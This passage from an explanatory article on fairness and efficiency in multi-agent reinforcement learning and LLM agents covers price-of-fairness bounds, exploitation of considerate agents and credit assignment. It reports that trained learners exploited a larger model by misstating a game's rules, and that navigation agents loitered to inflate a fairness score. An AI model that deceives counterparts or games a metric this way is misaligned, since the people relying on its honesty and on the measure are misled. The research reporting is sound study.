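| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 36% |
| 9 | 44% | 64% |
| 25 | 64% | 85% |
| 100 | 81% | 96% |

An example with four agents shows where these losses come from. Two fast agents earn 2 per slot but can use only five of the ten slots each, while two slow agents earn 1 per slot and can use all ten. Each agent could earn at most 10. The largest total is 20, with five slots for each fast agent and none for the slow ones. Proportional fairness gives every agent 2.5 slots, so the fast agents earn 5 each, the slow ones earn 2.5 each, and the total falls to 15. This 25% loss equals the bound for four agents.

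The worst case has the same structure with more agents. About √n agents use the resource so efficiently that the plan with the highest total serves only them, while proportional fairness spreads the resource over all n. In large groups, proportional fairness can reduce the total to as little as about 2/√n of the highest possible, and maximin to about 4/n.

*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025), an anonymous journal submission, shows that the bound for proportional fairness is exact only when √n is a whole number. For two agents, the true maximum loss is 6.7% of the best total. For example, suppose two agents share ten slots. A earns 1.37 per slot until it reaches 10, and B earns 1 per slot. The best total is 12.7, with 10 for A and 2.7 for B. Proportional fairness gives each agent five slots, so A earns 6.8 and B earns 5, which is 6.7% less in total.

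These bounds describe the worst case, and the typical price of fairness may be much lower. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* cites earlier work that found only a small loss in a standard model of kidney exchange. A designer can use the bounds to rule out large losses in a small group whose members have similar best possible outcomes, but not to predict the loss in a large group.

### Why unequal best cases cost more

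The work-slot example loses 33% at α = 1, far more than the 6.7% that two agents can lose under equal best cases. It breaks that assumption, since A could earn 30 alone and B only 10. If A's best case is r times B's, and r is at least about 1.62, the manuscript's bound for proportional fairness between two agents simplifies to

largest price of fairness = (1 − 1/r) / 2

With r = 3 this is exactly a third, so the work-slot example has the largest performance loss possible for any division between two agents with these best cases.

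The prices below assume that A earns r per slot instead of 3 and B still earns 1. As in the rest of the example, maximin means equal payoffs.

| A's earnings per slot | Proportional fairness | Maximin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 17% | 20% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% |
| 10 | 45% | 82% |

With two agents, proportional fairness always reduces the group's total by less than half, because each agent gets half the slots. Maximin can reduce it by more, because as A becomes more productive, it needs fewer slots to match B, and the rest go to B, which earns less from each slot.

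When agents' best cases are unequal, the formal work on bounds uses a different version of maximin, which maximizes the lowest payoff measured as a share of each agent's own best case. In the work-slot example, this version gives the agents 15 and 5, half of each one's best case, which is the same result as proportional fairness. A designer who reads a figure for the performance lost under maximin therefore needs to check which version it describes.

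The unit of payoff matters even more. Suppose the designer measures each agent's payoff as a share of its best case, so that a slot is worth a tenth to either agent. Every division of the slots then totals 1, and the price of fairness is zero. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* treats such rescaling as legitimate when the numbers only express each agent's preferences. It is not legitimate when the numbers have a common meaning, such as minutes of delay for airlines or years of healthy life for transplant patients. Apples in Harvest are clearly a common unit, but satisfaction scores from two users may not be, and a price of fairness calculated from them could be meaningless.

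### Skilled teams and roles that nobody wants to keep

Fairness can reduce performance even when agents are equally able, if the task requires unequal roles. Grupen and colleagues measured this in 2022 with three identical pursuers chasing an evader. The evader's speed was fixed at 1.0, and the pursuers' speed, which represented their skill, fell from 1.2 to 0.4 during training. A pursuer faster than the evader can catch it alone, but slower pursuers have to work together. Teams with no fairness constraint learned to have two pursuers drive the evader towards the third.

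Grupen and colleagues called a team fair if a pursuer's identity did not help predict whether it made a capture. They tried two ways to achieve this. In the strict version, all pursuers used identical networks, so two pursuers that swapped places would also swap actions. In the softer version, each pursuer had its own network but lost reward for acting differently from its teammates, and a weight λ set the size of this penalty. They tested the trained teams at several speeds, with 100 chases for each of five training runs.

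With the softer version, fairness reduced captures little, if at all, until the pursuers' speed fell to 0.8. Below that, the capture rate dropped quickly when λ was high. With λ between 0.1 and 0.5, teams kept up their capture rate until a speed of 0.7 but were slightly less fair. Strictly identical pursuers began to fail below 0.9, whereas unconstrained teams still performed well at 0.5. Because the pursuers shared the reward for a capture, each missed capture reduced everyone's reward.

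The fairness scores are less informative at low speeds. Even unconstrained teams scored as fair there, partly because they caught the evader less often, and when no pursuer catches it, they all have the same outcome.

Grupen and colleagues concluded that fairness reduces performance more as skill falls, because weak teams need fixed roles. But their measure of fairness doesn't require every pursuer to follow the same policy. A designer could train an unfair team and shuffle its three policies among the pursuers before each chase. Each pursuer would then make a third of the captures on average, and the capture rate would stay the same because the pursuers are identical. The experiment therefore measures how much performance a team loses when its members must behave alike, which can be much more than it would lose by treating them equally over many chases.

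Rotating roles may take time. If one agent cleans the river while another collects 20 apples, and they lose 2 apples by swapping halfway, each ends with 9 and the group's total falls by 10%. Rotation also doesn't prevent a loss when agents differ in ability. If A and B take turns getting all ten work slots, the group loses a third of its total, the same as with an even split. Rotation also makes payoffs fair only on average, not in each episode.

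### The cost of equal journeys

In *Cooperation and Fairness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Aloor, Nayak and colleagues found that fairness reduced efficiency slightly in a navigation task, and by more as crowding increased. Agents had to spread out over a set of goals, one agent to each, while avoiding collisions. Fairness meant travelling similar distances, which the researchers measured as the mean distance divided by the standard deviation. Efficiency meant a short total distance.

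During training, a central procedure assigned each agent a goal at every step and rewarded it for getting closer. The efficient procedure minimised the total distance, while the fair one minimised the longest distance any agent had to travel. Aloor and colleagues also trained agents with the fair procedure and an extra reward for a high fairness score. In the tests, nobody assigned goals, so agents had to choose their own based on what they observed nearby. All agents had trained in groups of three, and each test covered 100 episodes.

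The figures below compare median results with those of agents trained on the efficient procedure.

| Agents in the test | Fair goals: fairness | Fair goals: distance | Fair goals and extra reward: fairness | Fair goals and extra reward: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +13% | −0.5% | +12% | −1% |
| 5 | +16% | +6% | +26% | +2% |
| 7 | +16% | +3% | +21% | +10% |
| 10 | +24% | +5% | +24% | +16% |

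Aloor and colleagues emphasise the combined method's average result, a 21% gain in fairness for 7% more distance. But the extra distance rose from zero with three agents to 16% with ten. With ten agents, adding the reward to fair goals made the agents travel about 10% farther without increasing fairness. Distances remained quite uneven under every method. Even with the combined method, the standard deviation was about half the mean for three agents and three quarters of it for ten.

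Part of the extra distance came from crowded episodes, where, according to the researchers, agents that could not easily reach a goal sometimes loitered to improve the fairness score. Suppose three agents travel distances of 2, 2 and 5, which gives a score of 2.1. If the two with short journeys each wander a further 1, the distances become 3, 3 and 5, and the score rises to 3.9, though the agent with the longest journey gains nothing. The measure itself causes this levelling down, because a rule that rewarded only shortening the longest journey would give no agent a reason to wander.

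Agents trained with the combined method travelled 14% less distance on average than agents trained with randomly assigned goals, and were 5% fairer. They were also more likely to reach a free goal. With ten agents, 96% reached one, compared with only 79% under random assignment.

Total distance doesn't show which agents lost reward. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) adds penalties for unfairness to a standard learning algorithm and compares agents that have a sensitive attribute, a trait that should not affect how well they do, with agents that lack it. Fairness reduced both groups' rewards by comparable amounts, whereas in the work-slot example only A loses. A designer who assumes that a fairness penalty takes reward only from better-off agents could miss a loss among the agents it is supposed to protect.

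### Efficiency, comfort and fairness

When agents act for people, the group's total may leave out some of what those people give up. A household that runs its washing machine at night helps the power grid but accepts some inconvenience. Nikolić, Zuziak and Pournaras (2026), in *The Optimization Trilemma*, therefore distinguish system inefficiency, average discomfort, and unfairness, which is the standard deviation of discomfort across agents.

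Each agent has a list of possible plans, such as schedules for its appliances, and each plan has a discomfort cost. The agents try to minimise

γ × inefficiency + β × average discomfort + α × unfairness

where the three weights add up to 1. The agents form a tree. In each round, they propose plans from the bottom of the tree to the top, and decisions to accept or reject the changes travel back down. This is a search among fixed plans and not reinforcement learning, but it faces the same problem of weighing individual costs against the group's.

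Measuring unfairness normally requires every agent's cost, which the agents don't know. Nikolić and colleagues avoid this problem by passing along only the sum of the costs, k, and the sum of their squares, K. With N agents, the standard deviation of the costs is √(K/N − (k/N)²). If two agents have costs of 0 and 1, both sums are 1 and the standard deviation is √(1/2 − 1/4) = 0.5. The same sums give Jain's index.

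Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on artificial data, trips from a bicycle-sharing scheme and household electricity use, trying 5,151 combinations of weights. When efficiency and fairness had equal weight and comfort had none, all three settled within 35 rounds. Agents that pursued efficiency alone had very unequal discomfort. Agents that pursued comfort alone had equal discomfort but did not coordinate, so the system was inefficient. Nikolić and colleagues report that pursuing fairness alone preserved significant efficiency and made discomfort much more even, but they do not express the trade-off as a percentage.

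The results for the bicycle data are also inconsistent about who bears the discomfort. The discussion of convergence describes discomfort as evenly spread from the start, with little room for improvement, but the conclusion calls the same data a clear case of efficiency overburdening a small group. The electricity data support the method better, since unfairness dropped sharply there.

Even that drop needs careful interpretation, because the standard deviation is zero both when every household gets its preferred plan and when every household gets the same unpleasant one. In the electricity data, each household has one preferred plan with a discomfort of 0 and nine altered plans with a discomfort of at least 0.93. If 90% of households already have a plan with a discomfort of 0.93, the quickest way to reduce unfairness is to make the remaining 10% equally uncomfortable. A positive weight on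 average discomfort counteracts this, which is a good reason to keep comfort and fairness separate.

The weights were also hard to set. Inefficiency had much larger values than the other two quantities, so it dominated the score at most settings, including equal weights. Adjusting the weights was useful only between 0.9 and 1. A designer could rescale the three quantities before choosing weights, but would then have to decide how much inefficiency is as bad as a given amount of discomfort.

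### When fairness seems to cost less than nothing

By definition, the price of fairness can't be negative, because it is measured against the largest possible sum. Yet trained agents sometimes earn more with a fairness term than without it. In *Exploring the Efficiency vs. Fairness Behavioural Spectrum in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Kokkinogenis and colleagues (2025) extended SOTO, an earlier method for training agents on a welfare function, so that agents combined the recommendations of an efficient policy and a fair one.

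Their two test problems were traffic-light control and the Matthew Effect, a game in which agents that collect more become better at collecting. In the preprint, some mixtures outperformed SOTO and others outperformed a selfish baseline with a similar design, though no single mixture necessarily beat both. A designer therefore need not choose between the two extremes, and the best setting may lie between them.

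A mixture of own and group reward can beat a selfish baseline for two reasons. The selfish agents may be in a social dilemma, where consideration for the group raises the total by changing which actions earn the most reward. Or they may have learned badly, and a fairness term can help by giving them a clearer learning signal. Bad learning explains Xu and colleagues' first result in Cleanup, where agents trained on the plain sum collected only a third as many apples as those trained on logarithms. Measured against that weak baseline, fairness would appear to increase the number of apples collected by 200%.

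Learners can also miss outcomes that are both efficient and fair. In *Efficiency and fairness trade-offs in two player bargaining games*, Freeborn (2023) studied agents that had to invent their strategies as they learned. The agents often got stuck repeating strategies that had been rewarded many times, which kept them from reaching outcomes that were efficient or fair to both players. Exploring more, instead of repeating what had worked, could improve both efficiency and fairness, but that would not show that the two never conflict.

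A weak baseline can hide a loss in performance caused by fairness, as well as exaggerate a gain. Suppose the best possible total is 150, selfish training reaches 100 and fair training reaches 105. Fairness seems to raise the total by 5%, but the result is still 30% below the best. To estimate the loss, a designer should compare the fair result with the highest total that any method has reached in the same environment, including methods that ignore fairness. This may underestimate the loss, because a better method might reach a higher total. Part of the gap may also be due to poor training of the fair agents, so to isolate the effect of fairness, a designer has to train the fair agents and the agents they are compared with equally well.

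## What happens when considerate agents meet selfish ones

The training methods compared so far assume a closed system, in which one designer writes every agent's reward. In an open system, agents with different owners share a road, a market or a network, and any owner may prefer a selfish agent. A reward that works well when all agents are considerate can leave those agents exploited when they meet selfish ones, or lead them to stop cooperating.

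### How one selfish agent ends the giving

Suppose three of the four agents in the public goods game are inequity-averse, with β at most 1 and α at least as large as β. The fourth is selfish and gives nothing. If the three averse agents give equal amounts, each is level with the other two and behind the selfish agent. When one of them gives one token less, its payoff rises by 0.6, its gap to the selfish agent shrinks by 1, and it moves 1 ahead of each of the other two. Its designed reward therefore changes by

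0.6 + α/3 − 2β/3

Because α is at least β, this is at least 0.6 − β/3, which is at least about 0.27 because β is at most 1. Each of the three therefore gains by giving less, for any α and β within these limits.

The decline continues even when the agents contribute unequal amounts. The agent that gives the most earns no more than either of the others, so it gains at least as much from giving less as it would if all three gave the same amount. The largest contributor therefore always has a reason to cut back, until nobody gives anything.

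With α = β = 0.8, four averse agents could all have gone on giving everything. With one selfish agent among them, each averse agent gains by stopping:

| Averse agents giving all their tokens | Designed reward of each | Designed reward of one that stops | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.3 | 12.7 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 8.7 |
| 1 | −4.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 |

The gain from stopping grows as others stop. By the end, the selfish agent's payoff has fallen from 22 to 10, but the averse agents' payoffs have also fallen, from 12 to 10.

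Averse agents in larger groups can keep contributing despite a selfish member if each token still returns 0.4 to every agent. With α = β = 0.8, averse agents lose by reducing their contributions once the group has more than nine members, and with α = β = 1 once it has more than six. For a given β, a higher α raises these thresholds because it increases the penalty for trailing the selfish agent.

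### Agents that go on giving

Agents with a sharing weight w of 0.9 keep giving. When three of them give everything and a selfish agent gives nothing, each giver's designed reward is 14.25, and it would drop to 13.5 if that giver stopped. The three givers each receive a payoff of 12, while the averse agents end with 10. If only one or two agents shared, they would each end with less than 10.

Agents that lose reward only for being ahead can also be exploited. With α = 0 and β above 0.9, three of them would keep giving to a selfish fourth agent. Hughes and colleagues acknowledged the risk of this kind of exploitation in 2018.

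Language models trained on a shared reward are also easy to exploit. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested this with Trust-and-Split, a game in which two agents repeatedly divide ten coins. In each round, each agent gets a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and the two hands make each coin worth 10 to one agent and 1 to the other. The agents exchange messages, then each demands a number of coins. They average 50 each per round if they always give all the coins to the agent that values them more, but only 27.5 if both always demand everything.

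Piche and colleagues trained copies of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small language model, either on their own rewards or on the sum of both agents' rewards, which is equivalent to full reward sharing. Two agents trained on the sum earned 49.9 each. When an agent trained on the sum met a selfishly trained one, the first earned 17.5 and the second earned 50.6.

### Punishment

One remedy is to let players punish selfishness. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, describe the punishment experiment that Fehr and Schmidt used to check their model of how people behave. It kept the running example's group size and return per token, but gave each player 20 tokens a round. After seeing what the others had given, players could assign one another punishment points. The first point took 1 off the punisher's own payoff, further points cost more, and each point took 10%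 off the target's payoff for the round.

A player who kept everything while the others gave everything would get 44, compared with 32 for giving. If each of the three other players spent 1 on punishing the free rider, the three punishment points would reduce the 44 to 30.8, so free riding would earn less than giving.

Between 53 and 75% of players gave nothing in the final round when they could not punish each other. When they could, average contributions stayed between 50 and 95% of the endowment. Players punished others even when they would almost certainly never meet them again, which Fehr and Gächter attribute to anger at free riders.

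A software agent has no such anger unless its designer adds a substitute to the reward. A positive α can be that substitute, but reward sharing cannot, because a fine lowers both the punisher's own payoff and the group's mean. In a single round, an agent trained on a shared reward therefore has no incentive to punish, whatever weight the group's reward is given, even if the agent keeps giving.

Each giver can also gain by leaving the punishing to others. Retaliation is another danger in open systems. A selfish agent that can identify who punished it could fine the punisher in return, which would weaken the threat of punishment. Players in the experiment couldn't identify their punishers because they learned only the total number of points they had received.

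### Consideration that depends on the partner

An agent can also protect itself by considering others only as long as they cooperate. Piche and colleagues trained language models to do this with a method called Advantage Alignment. The agent's reward is still its own, but each update adds a term to its advantage, the measure of how much better an action turned out than expected:

extra term = c × (partner's advantage now) × (sum of the agent's own recent advantages)

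The constant c sets the strength of the extra term, and older advantages count for less in the sum. Suppose an action brings the partner an advantage of 3. If the agent's own recent advantages add up to 2, the extra term is c × 2 × 3 = 6c, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat the action. If they add up to −2, the term is −6c, and the agent becomes less likely to repeat it. The agent thus learns to help a partner when its own recent advantages add up to a positive number and to withhold help when they add up to a negative one.

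The table shows average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split over eight training runs.

| How the agent was trained | With its own kind | Against a selfish agent | What the selfish agent earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| On its own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| On the sum of rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| With Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained with Advantage Alignment lost little to selfish ones. Piche and colleagues also trained new selfish learners against fixed opponents to look for weaknesses. The learners ended up cooperating with the Advantage Alignment agents, but learned to take most of the coins when playing GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that had no special training for the game and ran with low reasoning effort. Some did this by misstating the rules, for instance by claiming that scissors beat rock, which the larger model accepted.

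The method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo3 7B, ended in malformed text. Training also requires each partner's advantages, which a competitor might not supply, though the trained agent doesn't need them. The agents also learned to reciprocate but not to be fair, since they exploited partners that never retaliated, earning 44.9 compared with 37.1 for agents trained on the sum.

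All of these tests involved two agents. In a larger group, withdrawing cooperation hurts all the other agents. If one of three givers in the public goods game punishes a lone keeper by no longer giving, the keeper loses 4, but so does each of the two remaining givers.

### Choosing partners

Considerate agents can avoid this problem if they can leave a selfish agent out. In the public goods game, each giver adds 4 to the payoff of every other agent in its group. When groups are drawn at random from a large population, givers and keepers have the same average number of givers among their three partners, so a keeper gets 6 more than a giver on average. Givers do better only if they average more than 1.5 more givers among their partners than keepers do. If givers meet only givers and keepers meet only keepers, that difference is 3, and each giver gets 16 while each keeper gets 10.

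Exclusion can sustain cooperation even among selfish agents. Fehr and Gächter cite a 1989 model by Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, in which players of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can expel defectors. Rational, selfish players then cooperate in every round but the last.

Agents can exclude a selfish agent only if they can recognise it and keep it away from what they share. Its owner could relaunch it under a new name, and nobody can keep it from using the same river or road. Records of past behaviour helped only a little in *CoopEval*, the 2026 comparison of cooperation mechanisms.

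### Prompting hundreds of agents

Evidence from language models suggests that considerate agents do especially badly in large, anonymous groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of many AI assistants that share an online service with limited capacity. The assistants can't identify or talk to each other, and if too many use the service heavily, it slows down for all of them.

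Consideration in this experiment came from a prompt, not from training. Willis and colleagues asked three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, for strategies that were either "Collective" or "Selfish", using four synonyms for each attitude. Each model first described a strategy in words and then turned it into a program. This produced 9,216 programs, which played games of 20 rounds in groups of up to 256. The games were:

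- a public goods game in which the group doubles every contribution and splits the result equally;
- a collective-risk game in which everyone gets a benefit if at least half of the players contribute;
- a common-pool game in which players harvest a stock that can collapse.

Players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

The Collective programs were mostly conditional cooperators. In the public goods game, the typical Claude or GPT program roughly followed a rule of cooperating if at least one of three opponents had just cooperated, while the typical Gemini program came closer to requiring all three. In groups of Claude or GPT programs, cooperation collapsed when the share of Collective programs fell to around 40%.

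Willis and colleagues then simulated competition among 512 users. In each of 2,000 generations, users could copy another user's model and attitude, and were more likely to do so if that user had earned more. The table shows averages from the last 100 generations of 100 runs. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100% at the highest.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
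|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to chance. Some groups of four happen to consist entirely of Collective users and do very well, so others copy them, but a group of 64 almost never has only Collective users. In the public goods game, group size also changed the incentives. A contributor gets back half of each unit in a group of four but only 3% in a group of 64. Under the reward-sharing formula, an agent would gain from contributing if its weight on the group's reward were above 0.67 in the small group, but it would need a weight above 0.98 in the large one. The public goods results therefore don't separate the effect of the number of agents from the effect of the changed incentives.

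The simulation also assumes that users know each other's payoffs, copy whoever does well, feel no loyalty to a model, and lose nothing by switching. Willis and colleagues present it as a warning about where competition could lead, not a forecast. The larger groups also did worse at the other selection strengths the researchers tried.

### Fair shares without consideration

Models that seem considerate without being prompted to be may only be following a habit. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) observed five models in a collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and give 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool misses its target of 120 units, an equal share of which is 20 per player, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p.

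In 550 games where all six players were copies of the same model, four of the five models gave about an equal share at every positive level of risk (p). Four also gave when p was zero. Concern for the group can't explain that, because giving at zero risk lowers a player's payoff and helps nobody. Huynh and colleagues then replaced words such as "disaster" with neutral ones, and in another version told each model that only its own final payoff mattered. The table shows the average number of units given when all six players were copies of the same model.

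| Model | Neutral wording, p = 0 | Own payoff stated, p = 0 | Own payoff stated, p = 0.1 | Own payoff stated, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

A single sentence from a user therefore stopped most of the pointless giving. With Qwen3-235B, the sentence also reduced giving at high risk, and that model's groups then never reached the target. Huynh and colleagues tested only one wording of the sentence.

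Each model also played with five scripted players that never gave anything. One player can't reach the target alone, yet the models gave between about 8 and 31 units per game. Three of them stopped giving almost completely once the target was out of reach, but Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 kept giving. Most of the other models gave less when they played with more copies of Grok 4.20, the most generous of the five. GPT-5.6 Luna gave only 10.5 units alongside five copies.

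A small shortfall could also make a considerate group miss its target. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave almost exactly an equal share, and six copies of it always reached the target. The group reached it in only 11 of 30 games when it included one copy of Qwen3-235B, which usually gave nothing in the last round.

Whether competition rewards such behaviour depends on whom an agent's payoff is compared with. Suppose p is 0.9 and five players give 20 units each, while the sixth gives 18 and skips the last round. The pool is 2 units short of the target, so the sixth player can expect 2.2 units and the others 2.0. The sixth player does better than the rest of its group, but it would have kept 20 units if it had given the last 2. Skipping spreads if users copy only the best player in their own group, but it looks like a mistake if they also see groups that reached the target.

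Huynh and colleagues found this pattern when they used the measured payoffs to simulate competition. Selection favoured Qwen3-235B in a population of six, which is a single table. Groups then reached the target in 47% of games at p = 0.9, compared with 76% if each model had been equally common. In a population of 30, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk.

This doesn't contradict the results of Willis and colleagues, who enlarged the groups that play together. Huynh and colleagues kept those groups at six and enlarged the population they were drawn from. The games also differ, because a player in the collective-risk game has a selfish reason to give when its contribution decides whether the group reaches the target, while a player in the one-round public goods game never has a selfish reason to give.

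### Training on moral rewards

Consideration might hold up better when it comes from training than when it comes from a prompt or a habit. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained Gemma2-2b-it, a language model with about two billion parameters, on moral rewards in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Their utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' payoffs. Their deontological reward, which was based on a rule, penalised the agent for defecting against an opponent that had just cooperated.

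The utilitarian and deontological rewards give an agent different incentives when it meets a defector. With payoffs of 4 for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 1 for being exploited, cooperating with a defector gives the two agents a total of 5, and defecting gives them a total of 4. A utilitarian agent therefore cooperates and gets 1. The deontological penalty doesn't apply to defecting against a defector, so an agent that counts its own payoff as well as the penalty can defect and get 2.

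The trained utilitarian agent cooperated whatever its opponent did, which leaves it open to exploitation. Tennant and colleagues also showed that moral training could make agents unlearn selfish strategies they had developed when trained on their own payoffs. Some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple games.

*MoralReason* (2025) questions how far this transfer goes, because the new games closely resembled the training game and the training was long. Its own method trains both the decision and the reasoning that leads to it.

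Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples instead of using rewards. One set of examples showed the best choices for a purely selfish player in a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves first, and the other showed the best choices for a "homo moralis", which gives some weight κ to the payoff it would get if everyone acted as it does. In the public goods game, giving one more token would change the utility of a homo moralis by −0.6 × (1 − κ) + 0.6 × κ. Giving raises its utility if κ is above 0.5, whatever the others do, so it could then be exploited in the same way as an agent with a high sharing weight.

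Prompts about morality are a weaker tool. Backmann, Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, placed language models in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas and public goods games where the most profitable action was unethical, such as breaking a contract. The models often did not act on the moral context, particularly when doing so would lower their payoff.

### What an owner would choose

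In a closed system, the designer can use a shared reward without worrying about outsiders, but should still test how the group copes with one selfish member, because training can produce one by accident. This happened in two of the eight runs with Advantage Alignment.

In an open system, an owner also needs a reason to choose a considerate agent. In a rough comparison based on the results from Trust-and-Split, an owner does better with a selfish agent if all partners are either selfish or trained on the sum of rewards. The selfish agent earns 27.5 against selfish partners, compared with 17.5 for a considerate one, and 50.6 against partners trained on the sum, compared with 49.9.

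An agent trained with Advantage Alignment is easier to justify. Suppose a share q of partners have the same training and the rest are selfish. The owner then does better with this agent than with a selfish one if

41.6q + 26.2(1 − q) > 30.0q + 27.5(1 − q)

This holds when more than about one partner in ten reciprocates (q > 0.1). The threshold is uncertain because the average reward between two reciprocating agents had a standard deviation of 8.5 across training runs, and no comparable figures exist for larger groups.

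## What should be compared, and who sets the weights

An owner or designer who wants considerate agents still has to decide what counts as a fair result. Most of the calculations so far compare raw payoffs, so four agents with 16 each are perfectly equal. This comparison makes sense if the agents do the same work for people with the same needs. If the work or the needs differ, there may be good reasons to prefer unequal payoffs.

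### One list of payoffs, four verdicts

Suppose four delivery agents earn 8, 16, 8 and 16. Two serve the north of a city and two serve the south. They have completed different numbers of tasks, and the people they work for need different amounts.

| Agent | Area | Payoff | Tasks completed | Payoff per task | Payoff needed | Share of need met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | North | 8 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 100% |
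| B | North | 16 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 200% |
| C | South | 8 | 1 | 8 | 16 | 50% |
| D | South | 16 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 100% |

The raw payoffs have a Gini index of 0.17, so they are less equal than the payoffs in the public goods game with a lone keeper. But every agent earns 8 per task, and both areas average 12. Judged by need, C gets half of what it should and B gets twice what it should.

Dividing the same total of 48 differently satisfies some of these standards and breaks others:

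| Payoffs of A, B, C and D | Raw payoffs | Payoff per task | Need met | Area averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 16, 8, 16 | Unequal | Equal | Unequal | Equal |
| 12, 12, 12, 12 | Equal | Unequal | Unequal | Equal |
| 8, 8, 16, 16 | Unequal | Unequal | Equal | Unequal |

The top and bottom rows have the same Gini index because the index ignores which agent gets which payoff. A designer who trains agents to lower it has therefore decided that work and need don't matter.

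### Priority awareness

People do take need into account. In the ultimatum game survey by de Jong and colleagues, respondents also imagined that their partner was ten times richer or ten times poorer than they were. Their average offers were roughly as follows:

| Partner | Offer from €10 | Offer from €100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times richer | 30% | 15% |
| Equally rich | 45% | 25% |
| Ten times poorer | 65% | 45% |

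Respondents said they would accept offers like their own, so they would also take less from a poorer partner. The median offer was 50% whatever the partner's wealth, so many people still split the money equally. People might offer poorer partners less if the money were real.

The Fehr–Schmidt formula can't explain an offer of 65%, because an agent that loses reward for unequal payoffs has no reason to give away more than half. De Jong and colleagues therefore gave each agent a priority, a number that represents its need or some other claim, and applied the formula to perceived payoffs:

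perceived payoff = h × payoff / priority + (1 − h) × payoff

The weight h, between 0 and 1, sets how much an agent's priority counts. Suppose two agents have priorities of 1 and 4. With h = 1, their perceived payoffs are equal when they get 20% and 80% of the money. With h = 0.5, they are equal at 38% and 62%, which is close to the average offer to a poorer partner in a split of €10.

This match is weak evidence for the formula, because the survey doesn't determine the priorities or h. The result also depends on the scale of the priorities. If they are 0.25 and 1 instead of 1 and 4, the equal point at h = 0.5 moves to 29% and 71%, although one priority is still four times the other. De Jong and colleagues also assume that the priorities are true and that every agent knows them. In an open system, an owner could gain by exaggerating its agent's need.

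Another of their surveys shows how much efficiency people will give up for a claim of this kind. Fifty staff and students placed a robot between two pickup points in a shop, where 60% of customers wanted the item at point A and 40% the item at point B. In the researchers' model, placing the robot at A gives the lowest average wait, 1.8 units of time, with A customers waiting 1 unit and B customers 3. Forty-five respondents placed it between A and the middle, which still favors the larger group, but by less. At the most common position, the waits are 1.6 and 2.4 and the average is 1.92, or 7% longer.

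### Credit by contribution

Payoff per task is a poor measure of contribution when agents depend on each other. Suppose one agent cleans the river in Cleanup while another collects 20 apples, and neither could get any apples alone. The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, imagines the agents joining the group one at a time and averages what each adds over every possible order. The cleaner adds 0 if it joins first and 20 if it joins second, so its credit is

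½ × 0 + ½ × 20 = 10

The cleaner and the harvester each get a credit of 10, though the cleaner's payoff is 0 and the harvester's is 20. An agent trained on this credit has a reason to clean. But the credit doesn't redistribute the apples, so the person whose agent cleans still gets none unless somebody shares them.

In the public goods game, an agent that gives all 10 of its tokens raises the group's total by 6, whatever the others do. An agent's credit, counting its original tokens, is therefore 16 if it gives and 10 if it keeps. If payoffs should match contributions, a lone keeper, whose payoff is 22, receives 12 too much.

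The work slots show that even contribution involves a judgement about who is entitled to what. Agent A could earn 30 from the ten slots alone, B could earn 10 alone, and the most they can earn together is 30. Their credits are

A: ½ × 30 + ½ × (30 − 10) = 25

B: ½ × 10 + ½ × (30 − 30) = 5

B gets a credit of 5 although the most productive plan gives it no slots, because the calculation includes what B could have earned from them if A were absent. If the designer thinks B has no claim to the slots and sets the amount B would earn alone to zero, A's credit rises to 30 and B's falls to 0.

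The calculation also requires much more computation in larger teams. Seven agents can form 128 different groups, counting the empty one, and the designer has to estimate what each group would achieve. In a learned environment, that means predicting how the remaining agents would behave without their teammates.

### Fairness between groups

Designers sometimes care less about individual agents than about whether one kind of agent does worse than another. *Using Protected Attributes to Consider Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a protected attribute as a characteristic that should not reduce an agent's expected reward. Its example is a city where people and AI systems both drive cars. The AI systems plan better routes and coordinate with each other, so the city might protect human drivers by giving them their own lanes.

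They adapted three standards from research on bias in machine learning:

- Demographic parity requires equal expected rewards for agents with and without the attribute.
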